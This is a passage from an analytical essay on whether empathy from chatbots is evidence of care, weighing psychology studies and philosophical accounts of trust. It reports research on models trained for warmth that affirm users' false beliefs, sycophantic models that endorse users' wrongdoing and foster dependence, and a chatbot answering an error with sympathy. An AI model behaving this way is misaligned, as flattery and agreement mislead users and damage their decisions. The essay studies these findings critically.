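*The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, an earlier version of Rubin and colleagues' work, let people choose between getting an immediate AI reply and waiting for a human. Some were willing to wait up to two years, including some who would get no reply and only wanted a person to read their story. Good wording can't explain why people would wait for a human who wouldn't reply. They chose to wait because they expected a human to empathise with them better.

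### Empathy as a forecast

The psychologist Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, offers an explanation in *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026). She proposes that people value empathy partly because it tells them what to expect from a relationship. Her account can be set out in steps:

1. Empathy takes effort, and people don't spend that effort on everyone.
2. When someone spends it on you, you learn that you matter to that person.
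3. You then expect the two of you to be closer, and expect more commitment from that person in future.
4. Empathy that is cheap, automated or outsourced is a weaker basis for those expectations.
5. So you value it less, even if the words are just as good.

Ong similarly told the Association for Psychological Science that empathy between people builds a relationship, so that he can turn to the other person when he needs help later.

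On this account, a comforting message is a costly signal, like the advisers' ten evenings with the widow, and it signals future commitment. That would make it useful to a trustor on Hardin's view of trustworthiness as well as Baier's.

*The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) reports experiments that varied the effort of the person telling a story and of the person responding. The effort people perceived from a human strongly predicted how much empathy, trust and support they reported. Wenger and colleagues also found that replies seemed more empathic when they seemed to have taken more effort. In their second and third studies, this link was stronger for human replies than for AI ones.

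But participants in all four of those studies thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had. If people preferred humans because AI empathy seemed effortless, they should have said the opposite. Wenger and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered as if the AI were a person. They may also have judged effort by the length and detail of the replies. Either way, perceived effort alone can't explain the preference for humans.

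Perry's account also has difficulty explaining these results because the people offering empathy were strangers. Rubin and colleagues' participants had no reason to expect anything further from an anonymous partner, and someone who waits months for a stranger to read her story does not gain an ally. Perry could reply that people carry over a habit from ordinary life, where they often see those who comfort them again. That is plausible, but it makes the account harder to test.

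Evidence about friends fits Perry's account better. *The illusion of empathy* describes two experiments in which participants judged messages for emotionally important moments more favourably when they believed the sender was a friend rather than a stranger or an AI. A dislike of machines would not explain the preference for friends over strangers. That preference may arise because a friend's message is a sign of a relationship that will continue. Participants also judged AI messages about a terminal illness more harshly than those about a birth, perhaps because a sick person has more need to know who will stand by her.

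### A friend whose message had help

Suppose your mother has just moved into a care home, and a friend types:

> so sorry about your mum. you did everything you could. i can sit with her thursdays if you want a night off

She doesn't like how this sounds, so she asks a chatbot to improve it, and you receive:

> I'm so sorry to hear about your mum. After all you've done for her, it's natural to feel relieved and guilty at once. I hope you can be gentle with yourself, and I'm here for you.

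The edited message reads better, and it may be right about the guilt. But the chatbot supplied that thought, so it isn't evidence that your friend imagined how you feel. The chatbot also cut the offer to sit with your mother on Thursdays, which was the only part that would require much of your friend and the best sign in her draft that she cared.

People seem to discount a comforting message from a person if they think an AI helped write it. When participants in Rubin and colleagues' studies suspected, without prompting, that an AI had helped their human partner, they found the reply less empathic and supportive. Zhao found no significant effect of such suspicions, but her sample was much smaller. She wonders whether people are coming to accept this kind of help.

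Whether it is fair to discount a message written with a chatbot's help depends on who uses that help. Suppose that without chatbots, 50 per cent of the people who care about you and 10 per cent of those who don't would send you a well-worded message. The likelihood ratio is 5, so a message from an acquaintance would raise the probability that she cares from 50 to 83 per cent. Now suppose that everyone has a chatbot, and that another 40 per cent of those who care and 50 per cent of those who don't send a message with its help.

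| What you receive | Those who care | Those who don't | Probability that the sender cares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-worded message, unaided | 50% | 10% | 83% |
| Well-worded message, with a chatbot's help | 40% | 50% | 44% |
| Well-worded message, and you can't tell which | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| No such message | 10% | 40% | 20% |

These figures are invented, but they show how chatbots can make everyone's messages weaker evidence that the sender cares. If you can't tell who had help, someone who wrote every word herself gets less credit than she used to. Silence also becomes stronger evidence that someone doesn't care. Before chatbots, 36 per cent of acquaintances who sent no such message would have cared about you. Now only 20 per cent would, because sending one has become so easy.

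Discounting a comforting message because AI helped write it would be a mistake with some senders. A friend who is dyslexic, or who is writing in her third language, may run every message through a chatbot, including those to her landlord. You can't infer how she feels from her using one for yours.

Help from an AI can also let a kind person say what she means. *Human 2.0?* reviews a randomised trial in which people replied to others who were seeking emotional support. Those who received suggestions from an AI improved more in the empathy they expressed than a control group did, especially if they had struggled with it at first. That is good for the people they were comforting, but if clumsy and skilful writers end up sounding alike, a reader learns less about the sender from how well she writes. The reader then has to look at something else, such as whether the message mentions details of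 the reader's own life.

### Prejudice and unfamiliarity

The AI penalty might come from a general mistrust of technology and have nothing to do with lost information. Ong and colleagues, who reviewed 23 studies, suggest that people mistrust technology, especially when it is new, according to a summary in APS Observer's *Teaching*. Wenger and colleagues also acknowledge that their participants may have been avoiding algorithms in general rather than empathy from AI in particular.

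A comforting message can work better in some respects when people believe it came from an AI, which a simple dislike of machines would not predict. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports an experiment in which 600 people took part in a simulation where a supervisor was rude to them for arriving late. They described the incident and all heard the same recorded message of support. Those who believed it came from an AI were less worried about what the supporter thought of them than those who believed it came from a colleague (3.0 against 3.5 on a five-point scale), and less anxious (3.2 against 3.7). A second experiment, with 1,099 people, had similar results when the human was a stranger working on a helpline.

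In a pilot study, people expected AI to have much less capacity for empathy than humans (2.7 against 6.4 on a seven-point scale) and less capacity to judge them negatively (3.8 against 6.2). The belief that an AI supporter has no attitude towards you could therefore explain both the penalty and the relief, because its kindness would be little evidence of good will and you wouldn't need to fear its contempt. A woman who wants to know whether anyone is on her side would do better with a person, but she might do better with a machine if she has embarrassed herself and wants to calm down.

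The penalty may also reflect extra warmth towards people rather than hostility to AI. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* reports that participants felt less close to a conversation partner labelled AI than to one labelled human. Those who cared more about the welfare of people and nature felt closer to partners labelled human, but no more or less close to partners labelled AI. Participants also wrote shorter messages to partners labelled AI, so they may have felt less close partly because they held back, rather than because they read the partner's words more sceptically.

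If unfamiliarity explains the penalty, the penalty should fade as people get used to AI. Festor and colleagues think this may already be happening. But Zhao's late-2025 replication found a gap at least as large as the original. Raveendhran and Foulk ran their two recorded-message experiments in 2021, before most people had used a modern chatbot, and the AI label was already reassuring then.

The philosophers Tagesson and Stenseke object to Perry's argument on different grounds. In *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (2024), they reply to an earlier version from 2023, in which she claimed that AI empathy fails to show that the recipient "holds any unique importance". They argue that the value of empathy can't rest solely on the recipient's attitude. For example, a parent's care is valuable even to a child who doubts it is genuine, and therapy can help people who think badly of psychologists.

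This is right about the benefits of empathy, since a good reply from a chatbot might calm even someone who resents getting it. But what you can learn about the author from a message is a separate matter, and it doesn't depend on your attitude either. A friend who is going to sit with your mother will do so even if you found her message insincere, and if nobody is going to, feeling differently about the message won't make it a promise.

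Tagesson and Stenseke also point out that attitudes can change. They cite an experiment in which people who believed that an AI had caring motives found it more empathic. This should worry anyone deciding whether to trust an AI, because the researchers changed people's beliefs about the AI's motives without giving it any. Tagesson and Stenseke also imagine an AI tuned to one person, which would treat her as more important than anyone else. This would answer Perry's complaint only if the AI's attention were really selective. If a company gave every customer an AI that treated her as uniquely important, no customer could infer from that treatment that she was.

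### Telling a fair discount from prejudice

An experimenter could separate the two explanations by varying the effort behind a message without changing the kind of author. Some participants would be told that a helpline volunteer wrote their reply for them, others that the volunteer pasted a stock paragraph, and others that an AI produced it. If people are reacting to lost information, they should discount the pasted paragraph heavily, even though a human sent it. If they are prejudiced against machines, they should discount only the AI's reply.

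The same approach would work for messages edited by AI. One friend might spend an hour rejecting a chatbot's suggestions until the message says what she means, while another accepts the first suggestion in ten seconds. A reader who cares about effort should give the first friend much more credit, but one who dislikes any use of AI should mark both down. Perry's experiments on effort are a step towards this test.

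These experiments would show what people respond to, but not whether they respond by the right amount. To find that out, researchers would have to follow the senders, for example by collecting real messages between friends, recording which ones a chatbot had helped to write, and checking months later who had visited, phoned or taken a turn at the care home. In the invented example, 83 per cent of those who sent an unaided message cared, compared with 44 per cent of those who had help. A recipient whose confidence fell to 44 per cent when she learned of the help would be adjusting it by the right amount. If it fell to 20 per cent, she would be treating some friends who cared about her as if they didn't, perhaps out of prejudice.

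## Chatbots trained to sound warm

If nobody will sit with your mother on Thursdays, you might tell a chatbot about her. It replies that you must be exhausted, that guilt is natural after such a hard decision, and that it will always be there for you. No person decided to write you this reply, whereas the friend who used a chatbot to improve her message still had to decide to write to you. To judge what the reply is evidence of, you need to know how companies get their systems to write this way.

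### Where the words come from

A language model first learns to predict the next words in a large body of human writing, including many messages in which people comfort each other. Developers then train it further, often on people's ratings of its replies, so that it produces more of the kinds of reply people like. Both stages make a sentence such as "you must be exhausted" more likely, because people often write it to carers and carers like to read it. Training could therefore produce the sentence whether or not anything in the system resembled concern.

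Mark Thornton compares chatbot empathy to the average of many people's guesses of a cow's weight, which fits this history. "We are getting a synthesis of human empathy," he told the Association for Psychological Science. If he is right, the remark about guilt is decent evidence that people who move a parent into care often feel guilty, which may be comforting to know. It is weaker evidence about you, since it applies only as far as you resemble the people who wrote such things before.

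Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, sorted comforting language into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing what someone said, validating their feelings, giving advice and asking questions. They then compared how people and three models replied to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. One template fitted 83 to 90 per cent of the models' replies and 40 per cent of the human ones. It opens with an optional expression of emotion, alternates paraphrase with validation, and then moves on to advice and information, with more reassurance in between.

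The researchers had designed the template to fit those replies, so their second sample was a fairer test. It used three newer models and 1,000 posts. The template fitted 60 to 83 per cent of the models' replies but only 6 per cent of popular comments by Reddit users. In that sample, a reply that followed the template was about eleven times as likely to come from a model as from a person. In the first sample the ratio was about two, perhaps because the human writers had studied psychology and were writing for pay.

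A reply that follows a fixed form isn't necessarily insincere, since letters of condolence follow one too. But a tactic used in nearly every reply reveals little about any particular case. GPT-4o validated people's feelings in 96 per cent of its replies, so its validation is hardly evidence that your feelings are reasonable. The models in the first sample also asked questions in at most 11 per cent of their replies, although asking questions helped couples understand each other in the experiments by Eyal and colleagues. All six models are now old, and newer ones may ask more.

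### Making a model warmer

Developers can also train for warmth directly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) define a model's warmth as the degree to which its output leads users to infer positive intent. By that definition, a warmer model gives users stronger signs of good will.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), a preprint, used GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 real conversations more warmly without changing the facts. The instructions, which the preprint includes, were to offer "sincere reassurance", validate the user's feelings, and use a tone "suggesting ongoing rapport". On Perry's account, people value empathy partly because it promises a continuing relationship, but here that promise came from an instruction in a prompt.

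Ibrahim and her co-authors then trained five models on the rewritten replies. Two passes through the data made the models much warmer, and training took only two or three graphics processors for four of them. Giving a chatbot a warm manner takes a developer very little effort compared with spending ten evenings listening to a widow, so developers can do it whether or not they care about their users.

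The original and warm versions of each model answered questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original versions got between 4 and 35 per cent wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points, with increases of 8.6 on the medical questions and 4.9 on general knowledge. The abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. The gap between the two versions changed when the researchers added something personal to the question.

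| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Overall, the warm models were about 40 per cent more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, most models asked whether coughing prevents a heart attack will answer that this is a hoax, while a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response".

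The warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training had not simply damaged the models. The exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on one test. The warm versions' replies were shorter, but correcting for length still left a 7-point gap in error rates. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, produced smaller and less consistent effects.

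Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of making a model warm has this effect. Commercial developers use more elaborate training, stronger models have replaced these five, and users may not often express sadness when asking a factual question. The study also can't show why the effect occurs. The researchers suggest one possible reason: people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, so a model that learns warmth from their writing also learns to avoid contradiction.

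If so, a model's warm language predicts that it will agree with the user. Suppose a sad user asks an original model 100 questions and it gets 20 wrong. With a gap of 12 percentage points, its warm version would get 32 of the same questions wrong. Warm replies would make up 46 per cent of the 148 right answers and 62 per cent of the 52 wrong ones, so the likelihood ratio of a warm tone for a right answer would be about 0.75. This ratio applies only when comparing two versions of the same model. If two different products were compared, the warmer one might also be more accurate.

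Tactful people soften the truth too, often because they care. The kind liar in Levine and Schweitzer's experiment lied so that someone else would get more money, and people sensibly trusted him with money more than they trusted what he said. But nobody gains from believing that coughing stops a heart attack, so a friend who cared about you would correct you even at the risk of annoying you.

### Agreement that feels like understanding

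"Sycophancy" is the technical term for a model's excessive agreement or flattery. The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reported two experiments with 1,604 participants. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published a version in *Science* with three experiments and 2,405 participants. They found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In the experiments, a single interaction with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict or to repair it.

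Participants nonetheless trusted the sycophantic model more than the other one in both of the preprint's experiments. They also rated its replies more highly and were more inclined to use it again. An exploratory analysis found that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's perspective. Leaving out the other person's perspective may make a user feel that the reply takes her own. It may also be why participants became less willing to make amends, though the analysis can't establish this.

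In general, a flatterer's criticism is more informative than its praise, as an example with invented rates shows. Suppose you are right in half of your quarrels. A candid friend takes your side in 80 per cent of the quarrels where you are right and 20 per cent of those where you are wrong, so her agreement raises the probability that you were right from 50 to 80 per cent. A chatbot takes your side in 90 per cent of the first group and 60 per cent of the second. It agrees with you 50 per cent more often than she does, which is close to the difference that Cheng and her co-authors measured, and its agreement raises the probability only to 60 per cent. If either the friend or the chatbot tells you that you were wrong, the probability falls to 20 per cent.

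### What users conclude

People draw conclusions from a chatbot's warm manner about more than the quality of its advice. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Americans who had found a chatbot empathic. A few (the paper's term for at most five) expected an empathic chatbot to protect their information better. One compared ChatGPT with Flourish, a chatbot whose replies he had found empathic. He said that if Flourish's makers described it as meant for empathy, he would assume they made security a high priority, and he would tell it more.

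He sensibly started by reasoning about the company rather than the software. A firm that sells emotional support would lose customers if their secrets leaked. But it collects more secrets than other firms, and it can gain by using them to train models or sell advertising. Its chatbot could reply sympathetically whether the firm protects those secrets or uses them for gain, so users can't tell from a sympathetic reply how long the firm stores the conversation or who can read it.

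Most of the people interviewed thought that a chatbot could understand and help them but could not share their feelings or care about them. Almost all of them still reported telling it more when it seemed empathic, in some cases about grief or trauma, and most did nothing to protect their privacy. One found it easier to confide in a chatbot because it lacked "genuine empathy", so he wouldn't feel embarrassed. People can therefore reveal private information to a company even if they don't believe that its chatbot cares about them.

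Some participants also noticed when a chatbot offered sympathy instead of help. One felt manipulated when a chatbot that had failed at a task responded to his irritation rather than to the error. He took the expressed empathy as evidence against good intentions, and in that setting he may well have been right.

Twenty-one interviews can't show how common any of this is or whether the empathy caused it. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 115 people, mostly young adults, who each had 18 exchanges with chatbots. For about half, the researchers varied how much the chatbot showed that it understood the user's state of mind and how much it seemed to share the user's feelings. For the others, they varied its friendliness and competence.

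| What the researchers increased from minimal to maximal | Rise in trust (1–7) |
|---|---|
| Showing understanding | 0.5 |
| Seeming to share feelings | no significant effect |
| Friendliness | 0.6 |
| Competence | 2.3 |

Users found the chatbot more human-like when it seemed to share their feelings, but they didn't trust it more. Rubin and colleagues found something similar: readers rated messages of understanding almost as highly when they thought an AI had written them. Users seem to credit a machine with the part of empathy it can plausibly have. Competence had by far the largest effect, partly because the least competent chatbot was so useless. The questions also measured only general trust, and someone who trusts a chatbot on biology may not want to tell it about her divorce.

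For *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,343 people in seven countries who use AI for emotional support. Respondents did not distinguish between how empathetic a chatbot was and how human it seemed, and those who rated it higher on this combined quality trusted it more. But trusting a chatbot may itself make it seem more human. Older users and those of lower socioeconomic status tended to use chatbots for practical benefits, such as availability at any hour, whether or not they trusted them.

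### Masotti's gap between emotions and trustworthiness

In *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Joseph Masotti gives a general explanation of how displays of emotion mislead users. He argues that compassion and guilt are reliable signs of trustworthiness in people, so we habitually trust those who show them. We also tend to treat machines as if they had human psychology, so we trust a chatbot that shows compassion, even though this isn't a sign of trustworthiness in a chatbot. Masotti calls this the "Emotions-Trustworthiness Gap".

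In Masotti's example, a man called Alan tells a chatbot, FriendGPT, about his poor mental health. The chatbot answers that hearing this hurts and that it will be there when he needs it, and Alan comes to count on it. Masotti thinks Alan would probably have been right to trust a person who replied in the same way. In another example, a digital companion offends a man called Jason, then apologises with a pained face, and Jason believes it won't happen again.

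Whether empathy signals good will depends on who is showing it. Masotti allows that emotional manipulators exist but says they are not the norm. That is true of most people's friends, but much less true of strangers who call about an inheritance. His claim about guilt is also stronger than the evidence from trust games, which found that guilt-prone people were more trustworthy but did not test whether people who seem guilty are.

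The claim that we treat machines like people has more support, but the evidence is stronger for some parts of it than for others. Masotti cites a study in which 67 per cent of participants thought ChatGPT might have some form of consciousness, and others in which people were polite to computers they believed had no feelings. But most of the people Cao interviewed denied that chatbots care, and in Kadambi's experiment, seeming to share feelings did not raise trust. Alan, who trusts FriendGPT because it seems compassionate, may be less typical than someone who doesn't think it cares but confides in it anyway.

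Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that trust as an attitude can differ from trusting behaviour in this way. They describe a study in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones but changed their minds about equally in response to both. This makes one proposed remedy look weak, namely regular notices reminding users that their companion has no feelings. Masotti doubts that such notices would work, because the habit is so strong. In 2001, researchers spent half an hour showing children that a robot called Cog was only a list of instructions, and within minutes the children were competing for its attention again. The notices would also tell many adult users something they already believe.

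### Is every chatbot untrustworthy?

Masotti's boldest premise is that most current AI systems fail every major account of trustworthiness. Of the three he considers, the first requires a trustee to do the right thing for the right reasons, the second to treat someone's reliance on it as a reason to act, and the third to be reliable because it shares relevant values with the person trusting it.

On the second account, Masotti compares chatbots with calculators, which give the same answer however much you depend on it. But a chatbot's answer may well change if you write that you are about to act on it. The warmth study supports his view better. A trustee of the kind Karen Jones describes would take more care with someone vulnerable, but when users expressed sadness, the warm models responded with more mistakes, and the gap between them and the originals widened.

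On the third account, Masotti writes that products like the companion app Replika exist to sell subscriptions, a goal users don't value. But that is the company's motive, and a baker's wish for profit doesn't make the bread bad. Masotti also agrees that we trust others with particular things. For example, a model might reliably put accuracy first when a user asks about drug doses but still flatter her about her poetry.

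His three accounts also leave out two from the philosophical debate. On Hawley's view, trustworthiness means avoiding unfulfilled commitments, and it is doubtful that FriendGPT can make a commitment. Its owner can make one, and could break it by closing the service. Replika's users were distressed when the company removed some features. On Hardin's view, trustworthiness depends on an interest in continuing the relationship, which a company that lives on subscriptions has. If Hardin's account made such a company trustworthy, that would be a problem for the account, because wanting to keep customers gives a company a reason to please them, but a reason to serve their interests only where they can tell the difference. Participants in Cheng's experiments were more inclined to return to the model that flattered them.

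So Masotti has not shown that chatbots fail every major account. But his most useful point doesn't depend on that claim. He argues that FriendGPT's imitation of compassion is no evidence that it will support Alan for years, even if it will. Similarly, a trustworthy system's words are no evidence that it is trustworthy if an untrustworthy one would have produced the same words.

### Could a machine have good will?

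Masotti assumes that present systems have no emotions, or none of the relevant kind, and cites the view that emotions involve a body that has to keep itself alive. If good will is a feeling of that sort, no chatbot has it. But Baier understands good will as concern for someone's interests for her own sake, and it isn't obvious that such concern has to be felt. Kant's cold man would get you to hospital at five in the morning without feeling anything for you. We can imagine a machine that gives weight to your interests in new situations, including those where flattery would get it a better rating and nobody is checking.

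Some philosophers would still refuse to call this good will. Everett and colleagues summarise the standard argument that AI lacks the mental states and motives that trust between people requires. One defence of this argument is that a person can care about you only because things can matter to her. This is a serious reason for doubt, and better tests of behaviour wouldn't remove it.

How a trustor can check a chatbot for good will depends on which kind she needs. If she needs a stable tendency to put her interests ahead of winning her approval, she can look at cases where the two conflict, and the warm models did badly in those. If she needs it to feel concern, its words won't help her tell whether it does, because people have written so much about their feelings that a model trained on their writing could describe concern well without having any.

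### Comfort and reliance without good will

A chatbot's reply may help someone even if it is poor evidence of good will. *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) argues that human welfare could improve if AI helped more people feel heard and cared for. Its co-authors include both Jason D'Cruz, who defended empathy in judging GH's case, and Paul Bloom, the critic who compared empathy to a spotlight. All four leave aside whether a machine can really empathise and ask how its expressions of empathy affect the people who receive them.

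People tire of empathising, avoid it with strangers and favour their own group. In the researchers' informal tests, ChatGPT did none of these things, and it didn't bend the rules for someone it had expressed sympathy for, as people sometimes do. A man whose sullen manner puts off a loan officer might get a more patient hearing from a chatbot.

They also list dangers. A company that hid the source of the empathy would be deceiving people, and a company that used the empathy to steer people could make them act against their own interests. Unconditional sympathy might encourage someone who wants to exploit a partner, and Cheng and colleagues later found something similar. In a later essay, *AI Alarmism Trades on Fear, Not Facts*, Inzlicht and Cameron call themselves "cautious optimists".

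Thornton (2026) is less optimistic. In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, he compares AI empathy with a placebo and suggests that even clear benefits might not justify using it. A sugar pill can ease a patient's pain, but a doctor who presents it as medicine still deceives her. The comparison is strongest for users who believe the chatbot's concern is real. Users who told Cao that the concern was simulated but still found it comforting are more like patients who know they are taking a placebo.

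People can also sensibly rely on a system without assuming it means well. You rely on a blood-pressure monitor because someone has tested it, and a chatbot that explains tax forms correctly in 99 cases out of 100 deserves the same kind of reliance. Masotti discusses the proposal that developers should aim for reliable AI and give up on trustworthy AI. In *What Is Required for Empathic AI?*, Schaich Borg and Read (2024) use three medical examples to argue that the empathic abilities a system needs depend on its job. For instance, a program that spots distress in a patient's messages and alerts a nurse has to read the patient accurately, but it doesn't need to comfort anyone.

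### What would make the words evidence

Developers could make a chatbot's sympathy count as evidence by tying it to the chatbot's conduct. Masotti considers designing systems so that the emotions they display always match how they will behave. Suppose testers give a model 1,000 conversations in which a user holds a harmful false belief. The model corrects the belief in 700 of them and goes along with it in 300. If it expresses concern in 95 per cent of both groups, the likelihood ratio is 1. Now suppose the developer trains it to express concern in only 10 per cent of the 300. The ratio becomes 9.5, and a user who reads an expression of concern can be 96 per cent confident that the model has corrected her, up from 70 per cent.

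The training in the warmth study did the reverse by adding warmth to every reply, regardless of its quality. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. That would help users, but if the model stayed equally warm when it gave in, users still couldn't judge a reply by its warmth. Masotti adds that people in different cultures read the same emotion differently, and that a company can change its system whenever it likes. A ratio measured on one version may therefore not hold for the next.

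Researchers could also look inside the model. When Sahin, Webb and Frankland did this for false beliefs, they found machinery that seemed to track out-of-date photographs as well. For concern, researchers would need to find an internal state that is active both when a model writes sympathetically and when it protects the user's interests, then strengthen or suppress that state and check that the words and the conduct changed together. Even then, that state might be a tendency to please, which could also drive both the sympathetic words and much of the helpful behaviour. Concern and a tendency to please would lead to different behaviour only when the user wanted to hear something false, so researchers would have to test those cases.

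The remaining possibility is to learn what the developer is trying to achieve. A chatbot might reflect the good will of its makers, as a written rule can reflect the good will of the people who drafted it. But developers announce similar aims. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging" and that Anthropic wants a "warm relationship" with users. What a company gives up is better evidence. OpenAI reversed a change to GPT-4o's personality over concerns about sycophancy, which suggests some willingness to make a product less flattering, though bad publicity could also explain the reversal.

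One of the users Cao interviewed wanted an independent body to confirm that companies delete temporary chats. A company that secretly kept them would have trouble passing that check, however warm its chatbot was.
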